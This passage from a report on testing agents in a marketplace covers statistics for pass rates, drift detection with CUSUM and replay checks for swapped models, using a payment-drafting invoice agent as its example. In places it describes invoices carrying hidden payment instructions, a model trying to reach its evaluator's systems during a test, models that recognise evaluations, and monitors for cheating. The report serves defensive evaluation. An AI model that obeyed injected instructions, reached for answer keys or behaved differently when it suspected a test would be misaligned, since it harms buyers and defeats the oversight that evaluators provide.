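Suppose the operator gives the invoice agent 50 tasks and runs each one four times. The agent passes 184 of the 200 runs, or 92%. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number, so the result needs an interval that shows how much the pass rate could vary by chance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes a single figure as incomplete without a measure of its variance.

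A common choice is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed pass rate *p* in *n* independent runs, its two ends are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 87% to 95%. If the operator repeated the whole test many times, roughly 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

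This calculation treats the 200 runs as independent, and they aren't. If the agent can't read a particular supplier's layout, it will probably fail all four runs of that task, and the last three failures add little information. The intraclass correlation measures this effect. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At 0, repeated runs of one task resemble each other no more than runs of different tasks do. At 1, every run of a task gives the same result. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of runs is

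$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200 / 2.5 = 80 independent runs. Using 80 in the Wilson formula gives an interval of about 84% to 96%. This interval is approximate, but much more accurate than one that ignores the repetition.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, and for some agents it may be too low. The standard errors in the Thinkingbox results imply about 0.5 for the model Kimi K3 and about 0.8 for Claude Opus 5. The operator should estimate the correlation from the test itself, because it varies. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), for example, scored 947 cases from far fewer skills, and resampling whole skills instead of single cases hardly changed the interval.

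More runs of the same tasks can't replace more tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating these as 400 independent results would have given a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. Even unlimited runs would not have removed most of that error, because it came from having only 20 tasks.

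With a limit of 200 runs, the operator gets the most precise pass rate by running 200 different tasks once each, but this doesn't show whether the agent can repeat a success. Four runs per task is a fair compromise. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how many runs make an average score repeatable, using a common threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the standard formula, four runs give exactly 0.8 when the correlation between runs is 0.5.

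These intervals don't account for mistakes in the test. If the task set leaves out credit notes, for example, a narrow interval can still mislead a buyer who receives many of them.

### Whether the agent can repeat a success

A finance department cares whether an agent will handle the same kind of invoice correctly every week. Pass^k measures this consistency as the share of test tasks on which the agent succeeds in all of *k* repeated runs. The tau-bench paper (Yao et al., 2024) introduced the measure.

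An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can easily identify a good attempt, such as code that can be checked with tests. It is nearly useless for payments, because a clerk who gets four different drafts has to match the invoice by hand to find the right one.

If the agent passes *c* of *n* runs on a task, the standard estimates for that task are

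$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The tester then averages over all the tasks. With four runs per task and *k* = 4, pass^4 is simply the share of tasks with four passes. The invoice agent's 16 failures can produce very different values:

| Where the 16 failures fall | Pass rate | pass^4 | pass@4 | Correlation |
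|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks fail all four times | 92% | 92% | 92% | 1 |
| One task fails four times, two fail three times, one fails twice, four fail once | 92% | 84% | 98% | 0.5 |
| Sixteen tasks fail once each | 92% | 68% | 100% | Slightly below 0 |

The agent in the top row is the easiest to use, because once the buyer knows which four tasks it fails, they can send those invoices to a person. Pass@4 instead ranks the agent in the bottom row first. That agent can do every task, but it may fail a third of them and the buyer can't predict which, so somebody has to check all its work.

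Raising the pass rate to the fourth power, which gives 72% here, is a sound way to estimate pass^4 only if the runs are independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes. Every task must also be equally hard, and real tasks aren't. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its Thinkingbox runs. With that same chance on every run, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of the tasks, but it did so on 47.5%.

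A large *k* also needs many runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that passes 8 of 10 runs, which the formula scores at 2.2% for pass^8 and 100% for pass@8. That contrast is a useful warning, but ten runs of a single task are too few to estimate pass^8 well. If the agent's true rate on the task were 80%, its true pass^8 would be about 17%. The formula is correct on average, so its estimates are more reliable when averaged over many tasks.

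Results from 2026 show how far apart the three measures can be:

| Test | Agent or model | Runs per task | Pass rate | All runs pass | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | – |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | – |
| Thinkingbox | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | – | About 36% | About 78% |

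Kimi K3's pass rate is only nine points below Claude Opus 5's, but it completed far fewer tasks without a failed run. Listings that gave only pass rates would make the two models look closely matched. The average can also hide differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, passed 69% of its runs on retail tasks and 8% on car insurance tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task in two test sets. Their measure of overall reliability combined consistency, robustness and how well the models predicted their own failures. Over those two years, reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on a set of open-ended research questions.

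Publishers can't fix this just by turning off random sampling. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero for three smaller models and also removed a source of variation in the computing, two became more reliable and one became less reliable.

### What zero forbidden actions proves

Suppose the invoice agent takes no forbidden action in any of its 200 runs. The natural reading is that it never will. But an agent with a small chance of misbehaving on each run could easily get through 200 of them cleanly. If the true rate is *q* and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − *q*)^200. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

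$$(1-q)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

If an agent takes no forbidden actions in a set of independent test runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of forbidden actions is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. After 200 clean runs the limit is about 1.5%, so a buyer with 2,000 invoices a month could still see up to 30 forbidden actions a month. If such actions cluster on particular tasks and the effective sample is only 80, the limit rises to about 3.7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean independent runs.

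Software can hide this problem because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, a common formula for the standard error gives exactly zero when the agent never fails or never succeeds. A report of "0% ± 0%" looks certain only because of the formula.

Even 3,000 ordinary runs may be the wrong test for rare, serious failures. Say one invoice in 2,000 contains a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account. A random set of 50 invoices has about a 2.5% chance of including one, so passing all 50 is almost no evidence of how the agent would react to such an instruction. The operator has to write invoices that contain one. If it tests the agent on 200 of them, each with a different trick, and the agent resists every time, the agent probably obeys fewer than 1.5% of similar tricks.

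Multiplying the two rates would give less than one wrong payment draft in 130,000 invoices. That calculation is reasonable for accidents, such as an accounting system that fails halfway through a draft, but not for fraud, because a criminal who finds a wording that works will send it repeatedly. Any successful attack in the targeted set should therefore lead to a fix, not just a lower score.

Targeted tests for a payment agent should focus on amounts and recipients. In the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues analysed, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

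### Errors in AI judges

A program can check whether a draft has the right amount, but it can't easily detect whether a message to a clerk is misleading. Many testers use another language model to judge this, as AgentTrust does. That model also makes mistakes, so some of the results counted in the pass rate will be wrong.

People can measure these mistakes by grading a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose an AI judge had graded all 200 of the invoice agent's runs. Two accountants regrade the 16 failures and a random 50 of the 184 passes. They find that 2 of the failures were really passes, and that 3 of the 50 passes, or 6%, were really failures. The best estimate of the true number of passes is then

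$$184 \times 0.94 + 2 \approx 175$$

or 87.5% of the runs instead of 92%. The correction is itself uncertain. Three errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 16%, so between 4 and 30 of the judge's passes may be wrong. When a result is close to the pass mark, the accountants should grade more runs.

A check on an AI judge needs to sample both its approvals and its objections, because the judge may be good at one and poor at the other. Li and colleagues used two AI judges to check whether their simulated users had kept to the facts of each task, and two people reviewed 120 of the messages. The reviewers mostly agreed with the judges' approvals, but agreed much less often with their objections.

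The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar method to check an automated monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff tried the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases it misses. AISI therefore presents its counts as minimums. A marketplace that uses an AI judge to count forbidden actions should do the same.

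A new version of the judge's model can change its verdicts, so the operator needs to recalibrate the judge after each update. The operator should also try to fool the judge, as Hsu and colleagues recommend. The simplest protection is to use a judge only for checks that a program can't do.

### Publishers and models that recognise the test

As with ASSERT's scenarios, the operator should keep some of the 50 tasks hidden from publishers and can publish the rest as examples. An agent that passes 98% of the published tasks but only 80% of equally hard hidden ones has probably learned the examples. Its publisher might not have meant to cheat, since good developers fix the failures in a test report.

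Buyers then have to trust a test they can't see. The operator can reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the hidden set before testing starts. An auditor with access to the tasks can later confirm that every publisher got the same ones.

A publisher that hosts its own agent can read the hidden tasks as soon as the operator uses them, because its servers receive every test request. The operator therefore has to keep replacing tasks, and should assume that any task it has sent to a hosted agent is now public.

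A publisher can beat a hidden test set without any leak by submitting the same agent repeatedly. If the pass mark is 190 out of 200 independent runs, an agent with a true pass rate of 92% has about a 7% chance of reaching it by luck. Over ten submissions, it has about an even chance of passing at least once. The operator should limit attempts and state on the listing how many the publisher needed.

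An agent may also look for the answers itself. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The answer key and scoring program should be kept where the agent cannot reach them.

Some models recognise that they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

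A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual. In its report on the same model, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the report gave little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct a pass rate simply by subtracting a few points.

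An operator can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic supplier names, untidy scans and a normal number of irrelevant emails. It can also run some tasks twice, once unchanged and once with an obvious sign of a test, such as a supplier called "Test Supplier 1". If the agent opens the payroll mailbox only in the realistic version, that suggests it behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it behaves the same way in both versions, that is weaker evidence that recognition makes no difference, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

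### Stating the result on a listing

A bare "92% accurate" on a listing leaves out almost everything a buyer needs. The invoice agent's entry could look like this, using the middle pattern of failures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.4.0, with model-5 of 14 September 2026 |
| Date and tester | 3 December 2026, by the marketplace |
| Task set | Invoice matching, set 3: 50 tasks based on real invoices, 35 of them hidden from the publisher |
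| Runs | 200, four per task; first submission |
| Grading | Software checked the final data; an AI judge checked messages, and people regraded a sample |
| Pass rate | 184 of 200, or 92% (95% interval 84% to 96%, allowing for repeated tasks) |
| All four runs passed | 42 of 50 tasks, or 84% |
| Forbidden actions, ordinary tasks | 0 in 200 runs; a true rate of up to 1.5% remains possible if runs are independent |
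| Forbidden actions, hostile invoices | 0 in 200 runs, each with a different hidden instruction; same limit |

Buyers can compare two agents only if both took the same test, so they need the number that identifies each agent's task set. Even then, overlapping intervals often mean the test was too small to show which agent is better. Hsu and colleagues keep each measure separate and advise against a single overall grade, although one would be easier to read.

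The entry should also show when it stops being valid. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, each result has an end date and a list of changes that cancel it early, such as a new model, an extra tool or wider access. They also tie each result to one customer's installation, since the same product can be safe with read-only access and dangerous with a login that allows payments. A marketplace can't test every installation, but it can publish the tasks it doesn't need to hide, so that a finance department can run them on its own accounting system before it lets the agent draft a real payment.

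## Detecting behavioural drift

The 92% pass rate on the invoice agent's listing comes from testing version 1.4.0 on 3 December. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an agent behaves on comparable tasks. An operator can detect it only by retesting, and a lower second result doesn't always mean the agent has changed.

### Four causes of one fall

Suppose a finance department uses an AI judge to grade the agent's real work, and in February the success rate drops from 92% to 85%. The publisher may have released a worse version. The model provider or a tool provider may have changed something. The department may have taken on suppliers with messier invoices. Or the company behind the judge's model may have updated it, and the new version grades more strictly.

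To tell these apart, the operator needs a fixed test set, with the same invoices, starting data and success criteria each time. It also needs a frozen reference version, which is a complete copy of 1.4.0 with its instructions and settings. The third requirement is a fixed judge, whose model and grading instructions stay the same. The fixed judge grades both test columns below:

| What changed | Department's judge regrades December's outputs | Frozen version takes the fixed test | Current version takes the fixed test |
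|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Same grades | Same pass rate | Lower pass rate |
| The model or a tool | Same grades | Lower | Lower |
| Users' requests | Same grades | Same | Same |
| The department's judge | Different grades | Same | Same |

The frozen version still calls the live model and tools, so testing it reveals a change in either. The operator can then repeat the test with tool results saved in December. If the pass rate recovers, a tool caused the fall; otherwise, the model is the likelier cause.

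Publishers make behavioural drift harder to detect when they change the model and the instructions in one release. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates that as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change alone before testing them together.

Two samples of a model's behaviour will differ somewhat even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much apparent drift is only noise. Kaplan also explains that an imperfect judge can still detect drift, because mistakes it makes both before and after a change cancel out in the comparison. They don't cancel if the judge can't see the change at all, for instance if the agent starts using wrong bank accounts and the judge never looks at account numbers.

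A fixed test set also becomes less representative as users' requests change, so *RADE* (2026) recommends running a fresh set alongside the permanent one after each update. Whenever the operator replaces tasks, it should run the old and new ones on the same version of the agent to see how much of any difference in results comes from the tasks.

### When to test again

Colon tells publishers to re-evaluate an agent after a model update, a prompt change, a new data source, an added tool or a marked shift in how customers use the product. For an agent that drafts payments, a marketplace should also require re-evaluation after wider permissions, a reworded tool description, a new model setting or any serious complaint. Software can detect many of these changes by comparing the new manifest with the old one.

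Other changes happen on someone else's servers and leave the manifest untouched. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that model providers alter a model's weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing its address. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that such changes take from a day to several weeks to notice. Any agent that relies on a hosted model or tool, as most do, therefore needs scheduled tests.

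How often to test an agent depends on what could go wrong between tests. The invoice agent may draft up to €25,000 of payments a day, so with monthly tests it could prepare €750,000 of payments between one test and the next. A few test runs every day would suit it better, while a tool that converts dates can be tested much less often.

### What to watch besides the pass rate

An agent that has drifted usually still returns normal-looking answers, so a monitor that counts error messages won't detect the drift. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, it sometimes fails to do so. Nothing crashes, and the problem continues for weeks before falling satisfaction scores reveal it.

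Several other signals can give an earlier warning, though each may have a harmless explanation:

| Signal | Possible warning from the invoice agent | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tools called | It drafts more payments without opening the purchase order | More invoices need no order |
| Refusals and flags | It flags 3% of invoices instead of 12% | Suppliers now quote order numbers correctly |
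| Number of steps | It takes twice as many steps per invoice | A tool now returns long results in several parts |
| Cost | Its cost per invoice halves overnight, perhaps because of a cheaper model | The provider cut its prices |
| Human corrections | Accountants change more drafts before releasing them | A new accountant is stricter |

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) includes human corrections among the signals worth monitoring. Corrections are close to what the buyer cares about, but a fall in corrections may mean either that the drafts have improved or that the accountants have stopped reading them. The buyer holds most of this information, so the operator has to arrange in advance to receive it.

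Totals can also stay level while individual decisions change. *RADE* measures this with the share of requests whose outcome differs between one version and the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here *g<sub>t</sub>(x)* is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as drafting a payment or flagging the invoice. Suppose that on 200 test invoices, the new version flags six that the old one drafted payments for, and drafts payments for six that the old one flagged. Both versions flag the same number of invoices, but *D* is 6%, and somebody should read those 12 cases. *D* won't detect a payment drafted for the wrong amount if both versions drafted one.

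Combining all the signals into one score is a mistake. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score did not change.

### How many runs it takes

Two hundred runs in December and another 200 in February may sound like plenty. Even if all the runs were independent, the comparison would miss a fall from 92% to 85% about 40% of the time. The number of runs required on each side is approximately

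$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two pass rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With 0.92 and 0.85, the answer is about 320 independent runs on each side. A fall half as large would need about 1,100.

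Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce this number, because the difficulty of each task then affects both versions equally. If 8.5% of tasks go from pass to fail and 1.5% go from fail to pass, the pass rate still falls by seven points, but about 160 tasks, run once on each version, would be enough.

Daily testing creates the opposite problem. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Over 30 independent daily tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is

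$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

People soon learn to ignore a monitor like that. The operator could make each day's test much stricter, but the test would then miss moderate falls. Sequential methods solve this by adding up evidence across days.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. It keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a change. For the invoice agent it could work like this:

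1. The operator chooses the normal pass rate, 92%, and the fall it wants to catch, to 85%.
2. It works out how strongly one result favours 85% over 92%. A failure is 0.15/0.08 times as likely at the lower rate, and the logarithm of that ratio is +0.63. A pass is slightly less likely at the lower rate, which gives −0.08.
3. After each run, it adds the matching number to the score. If the score would fall below zero, it becomes zero.
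4. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, such as 5, the software raises an alarm.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the steps of a model's reasoning, writes the rule as

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + Z_i)$$

with *Z<sub>i</sub>* as the number added for result *i*. Eight passes roughly cancel one failure, so the score stays low while the agent fails less than about one run in nine. Resetting at zero prevents months of good results from building up a credit that would hide a later fall.

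A threshold of 5 gives roughly one false alarm in 8,000 runs by a standard approximation, or one in a little over a year at 20 runs a day. If the true pass rate drops to 85%, the alarm comes after about 155 runs, or eight days.

These figures depend on knowing the normal rate. If the true rate had always been 88%, the score would tend to climb and an alarm would come after about three weeks, even though nothing had changed. The operator should therefore run the reference version many times before starting the monitor, and can also check the threshold against real records. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets its thresholds using only data from periods without a change, which keeps the false-alarm rate separate from how well the detector works.

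*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on each channel of an agent's activity data, and an operator could also run it on tool calls, steps and cost. Every extra monitor adds false alarms, so each monitor needs a higher threshold.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses an alternative called an e-process. It works like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the current model's scores differ from the baseline's. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can expect to make money. The test raises an alarm when the gambler has €20, and the chance of this ever happening with an unchanged model is at most 5%, however often the tester checks. The tester can also choose to ignore changes below a certain size. In experiments on models retrained to undo their safety training, the test needed hundreds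 of prompts and caught even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time.

### What the 2023 ChatGPT study showed

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers asked both models whether numbers were prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

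The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. On such a test, a model can score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so the post concluded that all the models were equally bad at the task and only their guesses had changed.

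The study's revised version, which has equal numbers of primes and composites, still shows a fall from 84% to 51%. The remaining disagreement about the March model is probably due to the choice of composites. The critics left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, at least half of which are even and therefore easy.

The revised study also found a change in behaviour that explains much of the fall. In March, GPT-4 followed the instruction to write out its reasoning, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it ignored the instruction, and its answers averaged about four characters. Without the instruction, the March model had scored only 60%. A user whose prompt had worked in March got worse results in June, but the study doesn't show that the model could no longer do the task.

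If every invoice in an operator's test set has a matching order, an agent that starts drafting payments for every invoice will get a perfect score, and one that becomes more cautious will seem to have become less capable. The test set should also include invoices that shouldn't match an order, and the operator should report the errors on each kind separately.

### Drift in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found larger reversals in behaviour under a single model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in simulated conversations with vulnerable users, through an address that OpenAI labels "latest". In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as encouraging a delusion had outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in set-up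 may account for part of the change.

Drift can also be an improvement. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. The Gemini service it used changed twice while the researchers were designing the test. On some of the most extreme topics, the newest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried this about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier versions.

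A setting can hide drift as well as cause it. Kaplan retrained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training material was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often it happens in commercial services. But a publisher that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money could expose a problem that earlier tests missed. The operator should therefore test payment agents with reasoning on and off.

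### Checking for a secretly swapped model

A publisher or a reseller of model access can save money by using a cheaper model than the one it declares. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to offer models from OpenAI, Google and others. Of 24 model services from three resellers, 11 failed an identity check based on the style of their answers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Failing the identity check is probable evidence of a swap, not proof, and a service that passes can still switch models later.

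One way to look for a swap is a replay check. The verifier takes inputs recorded from the agent's work, runs the declared model on them with the same settings, and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. Zhou works out what a series of passes proves, with the same calculation that gave the limit on forbidden actions after a clean test. If a substitute passes *n* independent checks, the share *ε* of checks that it would fail has an upper limit at confidence 1 − *α*:

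$$\epsilon \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With 100 passed checks and *α* = 0.05, the limit is about 3%. For a buyer with 2,000 invoices a month, that is about 60 invoices, and a dishonest publisher could choose which ones.

The bound assumes that the verifier independently draws inputs from the kind of work the agent normally does. It also assumes that the recorded inputs are genuine, the verifier can still run the real model, the server cannot recognise a check, and the substitute stays the same after the checks. The attack scenarios in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) include a provider that evades benchmarks and one that swaps models only at random.

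The comparison method has to suit the output being checked. For the invoice agent, the verifier should compare the amount, recipient and order number exactly, because two payment drafts can match in almost every character and still list different bank accounts.

Honest models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Zhou ran nine models from seven providers repeatedly at temperature zero and scored the character-level similarity of each model's answers from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Answers from different models averaged 0.114, so Kimi's answers were only slightly more similar to each other than to those of a typical pair of different models. The study's counts are inconsistent, since nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400. Newer versions have replaced most of these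 models. The wide spread is still a good reason to measure a model's reproducibility before relying on replay.

At the best single cut-off for this score, the false-alarm and missed-swap rates add up to about 43%, so Zhou combines four measures of similarity. Even an honest model with a 90% chance of passing each check would pass 100 in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. An unbroken run of passes is therefore realistic only for highly repeatable output, such as the fields of a payment draft.

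*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does not require identical answers. The tester asks a model many times to choose from a short list, for example to pick a number at random. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests in total, the test separated 16 models from one another in nearly every case. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit cost less than five cents.

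Changing a model's settings also changes the fingerprint, even if the model stays the same. For some models, even a neutral system prompt or a small change in temperature often made the test fail. The invoice agent has long instructions and might rightly refuse to pick a number, so the operator would have to test the publisher's model connection directly. But a dishonest publisher could supply a different connection for the test.

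### Who acts on an alarm

After an alarm, the operator should tell the publisher at once and run a larger test, repeating the fixed set with the frozen and current versions. If the test confirms the fall, the operator should warn buyers, naming the version, the date of the last good result and the kind of work affected. A buyer who already sends credit notes to a person, for example, may not care that the agent has become worse at them.

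If the fault could cost money, the next step is to restrict permissions. The buyer controls the accounting login, so it can let the agent keep matching invoices but stop it from drafting payments. Xie similarly lists suspending a single feature as one response to an alarm. The operator decides whether to suspend the whole listing, and should do so immediately if the agent calls an undeclared tool, drafts payments to unknown accounts or runs on a model that the publisher can't explain.

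*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents inside a company. When the provider releases a new model version, the company discards the agent's old baseline and immediately suspends the agent until it passes a new validation. Agents in the two highest risk tiers get no exceptions. In a marketplace, this rule could stop thousands of agents on the day one popular model changes. If the provider keeps the old model available, the publisher can test the new one before switching, as *Test Before You Deploy* recommends. If the provider changes the model without notice, the invoice agent should lose its permission to draft until it passes again. Returning to an earlier version of the agent won't help, because that version would call the same changed model.

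A drifting tool affects every agent that uses it. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) addresses this problem in telephone networks, where one company's agent may keep using another company's tool after the tool's maker has restricted it. When a tool loses trust, the proposed design notifies the other companies and requires the tool to pass through a monitored recovery period before it regains full trust. The software also searches for past decisions that the tool influenced while it was faulty. Sharma and colleagues have tested the design only in simulation, but a marketplace could copy the notices fairly easily, because manifests show which agents use which tools. If the accounting company's payment tool goes wrong, the operator can warn the buyers of every agent that depends on it, and each buyer can recheck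 the drafts made since the last clean test.

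## Checking and recording each action

To recheck past drafts, a buyer needs a complete list of them showing which version of the agent made each one. The best place to compile this list is a gateway, a buyer-controlled program between the agent and its tools. Every tool call has to pass through the gateway, so it can block bad calls as well as keep records.

### One payment draft, step by step

On the morning of Friday 4 December, a clerk asks the invoice agent to match the week's invoices. One of them comes from a paper supplier and is for €3,180. Drafting the payment takes six steps:

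1. The agent's software obtains a credential for this run, which identifies both the agent and the clerk.
2. The model asks to read the invoice and the purchase order. The gateway checks both requests and passes them on.
3. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the payment tool, the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the order number. Nothing has changed in the accounting system yet.
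4. The agent's software sends this text to the gateway, which decides whether to allow the call.
5. The gateway forwards the call to the accounting system, which creates the draft and returns its number.
6. The gateway records what happened and gives the number to the agent.

The decision in step 4 rests on five comparisons:

| What the gateway checks | This draft | A call it would not simply allow |
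|---|---|---|
| The credential | Valid from 09:10 to 09:25 | A stolen copy that someone uses the next day |
| The tools in the manifest | The payment tool, version 4.0.2, is there | A new function that releases payments |
| The manifest's limits | €3,180, which brings the day's total to €18,400 | A draft for €6,000 |
| The clerk's own rights | This clerk may draft up to €4,000 | A draft for €4,500 |
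| The buyer's own rules | The bank account is on file | A draft to an unknown account |

The agent may do only what both its manifest and the clerk's rights allow. If the gateway didn't check the clerk's rights, a clerk with a €4,000 limit could ask the agent for a €4,500 draft and get it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its user acts on the user's behalf.

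The gateway has to reserve the amount of each draft against the €25,000 daily limit before it forwards the call. Otherwise, if the agent has already drafted €20,000 today and two runs each request a €3,000 draft at the same moment, both requests could pass the check and bring the total to €26,000.

All of this assumes that the agent has no other route to the accounting system, so the gateway should hold the accounting login and the agent should have only a credential for the gateway.

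A gateway can also ask a person to approve an action. Colon (2026), in *Governing AI apps and agents for Marketplace*, divides an agent's actions into those that need human approval, those that can go ahead within set limits, and those the agent may never take. Colon suggests requiring approval for higher-impact steps, such as writing data, sending an external request or taking an irreversible action. An accountant already has to release every payment draft, so although a strict reading of this advice covers all of them, it makes more sense to ask only about unusual ones, such as a draft to a bank account that isn't on file.

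The approver should see the details of the call, rather than the agent's summary of it, next to the supplier's details in the accounting system. The gateway should also attach the approval to a hash of the call, so that the agent can't get approval for one amount and submit another.

### Why the agent needs its own credential

Giving an agent the clerk's password is the easiest way to connect it, but it lets the agent do everything the clerk can, and the accounting system will record the agent's actions as the clerk's. Nobody can lock out the agent without locking out the clerk. An access key shared by all runs doesn't identify which run or user a draft came from, and revoking it stops every run at once.

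A credential for a single run avoids these problems. It names the agent and the clerk, covers only the tools the run needs, and expires after perhaps 15 minutes, so a thief has little time to use it. The agent's software should keep the credential out of the text the model reads, since a hidden instruction in an invoice might cause the model to output it.

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. Its extension OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a standard since 2020, suits agents well. The agent's software sends the company's identity service one token for the clerk and one for itself, and receives a new token that names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the invoice agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the next token can list both agents. The earlier agent is listed only for information, so the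 accounting system should base its decision on the clerk and the second agent, which is now the actor. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a commercial product, gives agents their own identities in the directory where a company manages its employees' accounts.

However, token exchange doesn't require a new identity for each run. Sharif (2026) argues in *Agent Identity Framework* that OAuth "authenticates the container" and not the agent that makes decisions inside it. This document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 27 February 2027.

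Sharif proposes a signed "agent passport" for each running copy of an agent, so two copies of version 1.4.0 would have different passports. Each copy would also sign every operation, adding the time and a number that it never reuses. Without that number, someone who intercepted the signed payment request for €3,180 could send it again and create a second draft.

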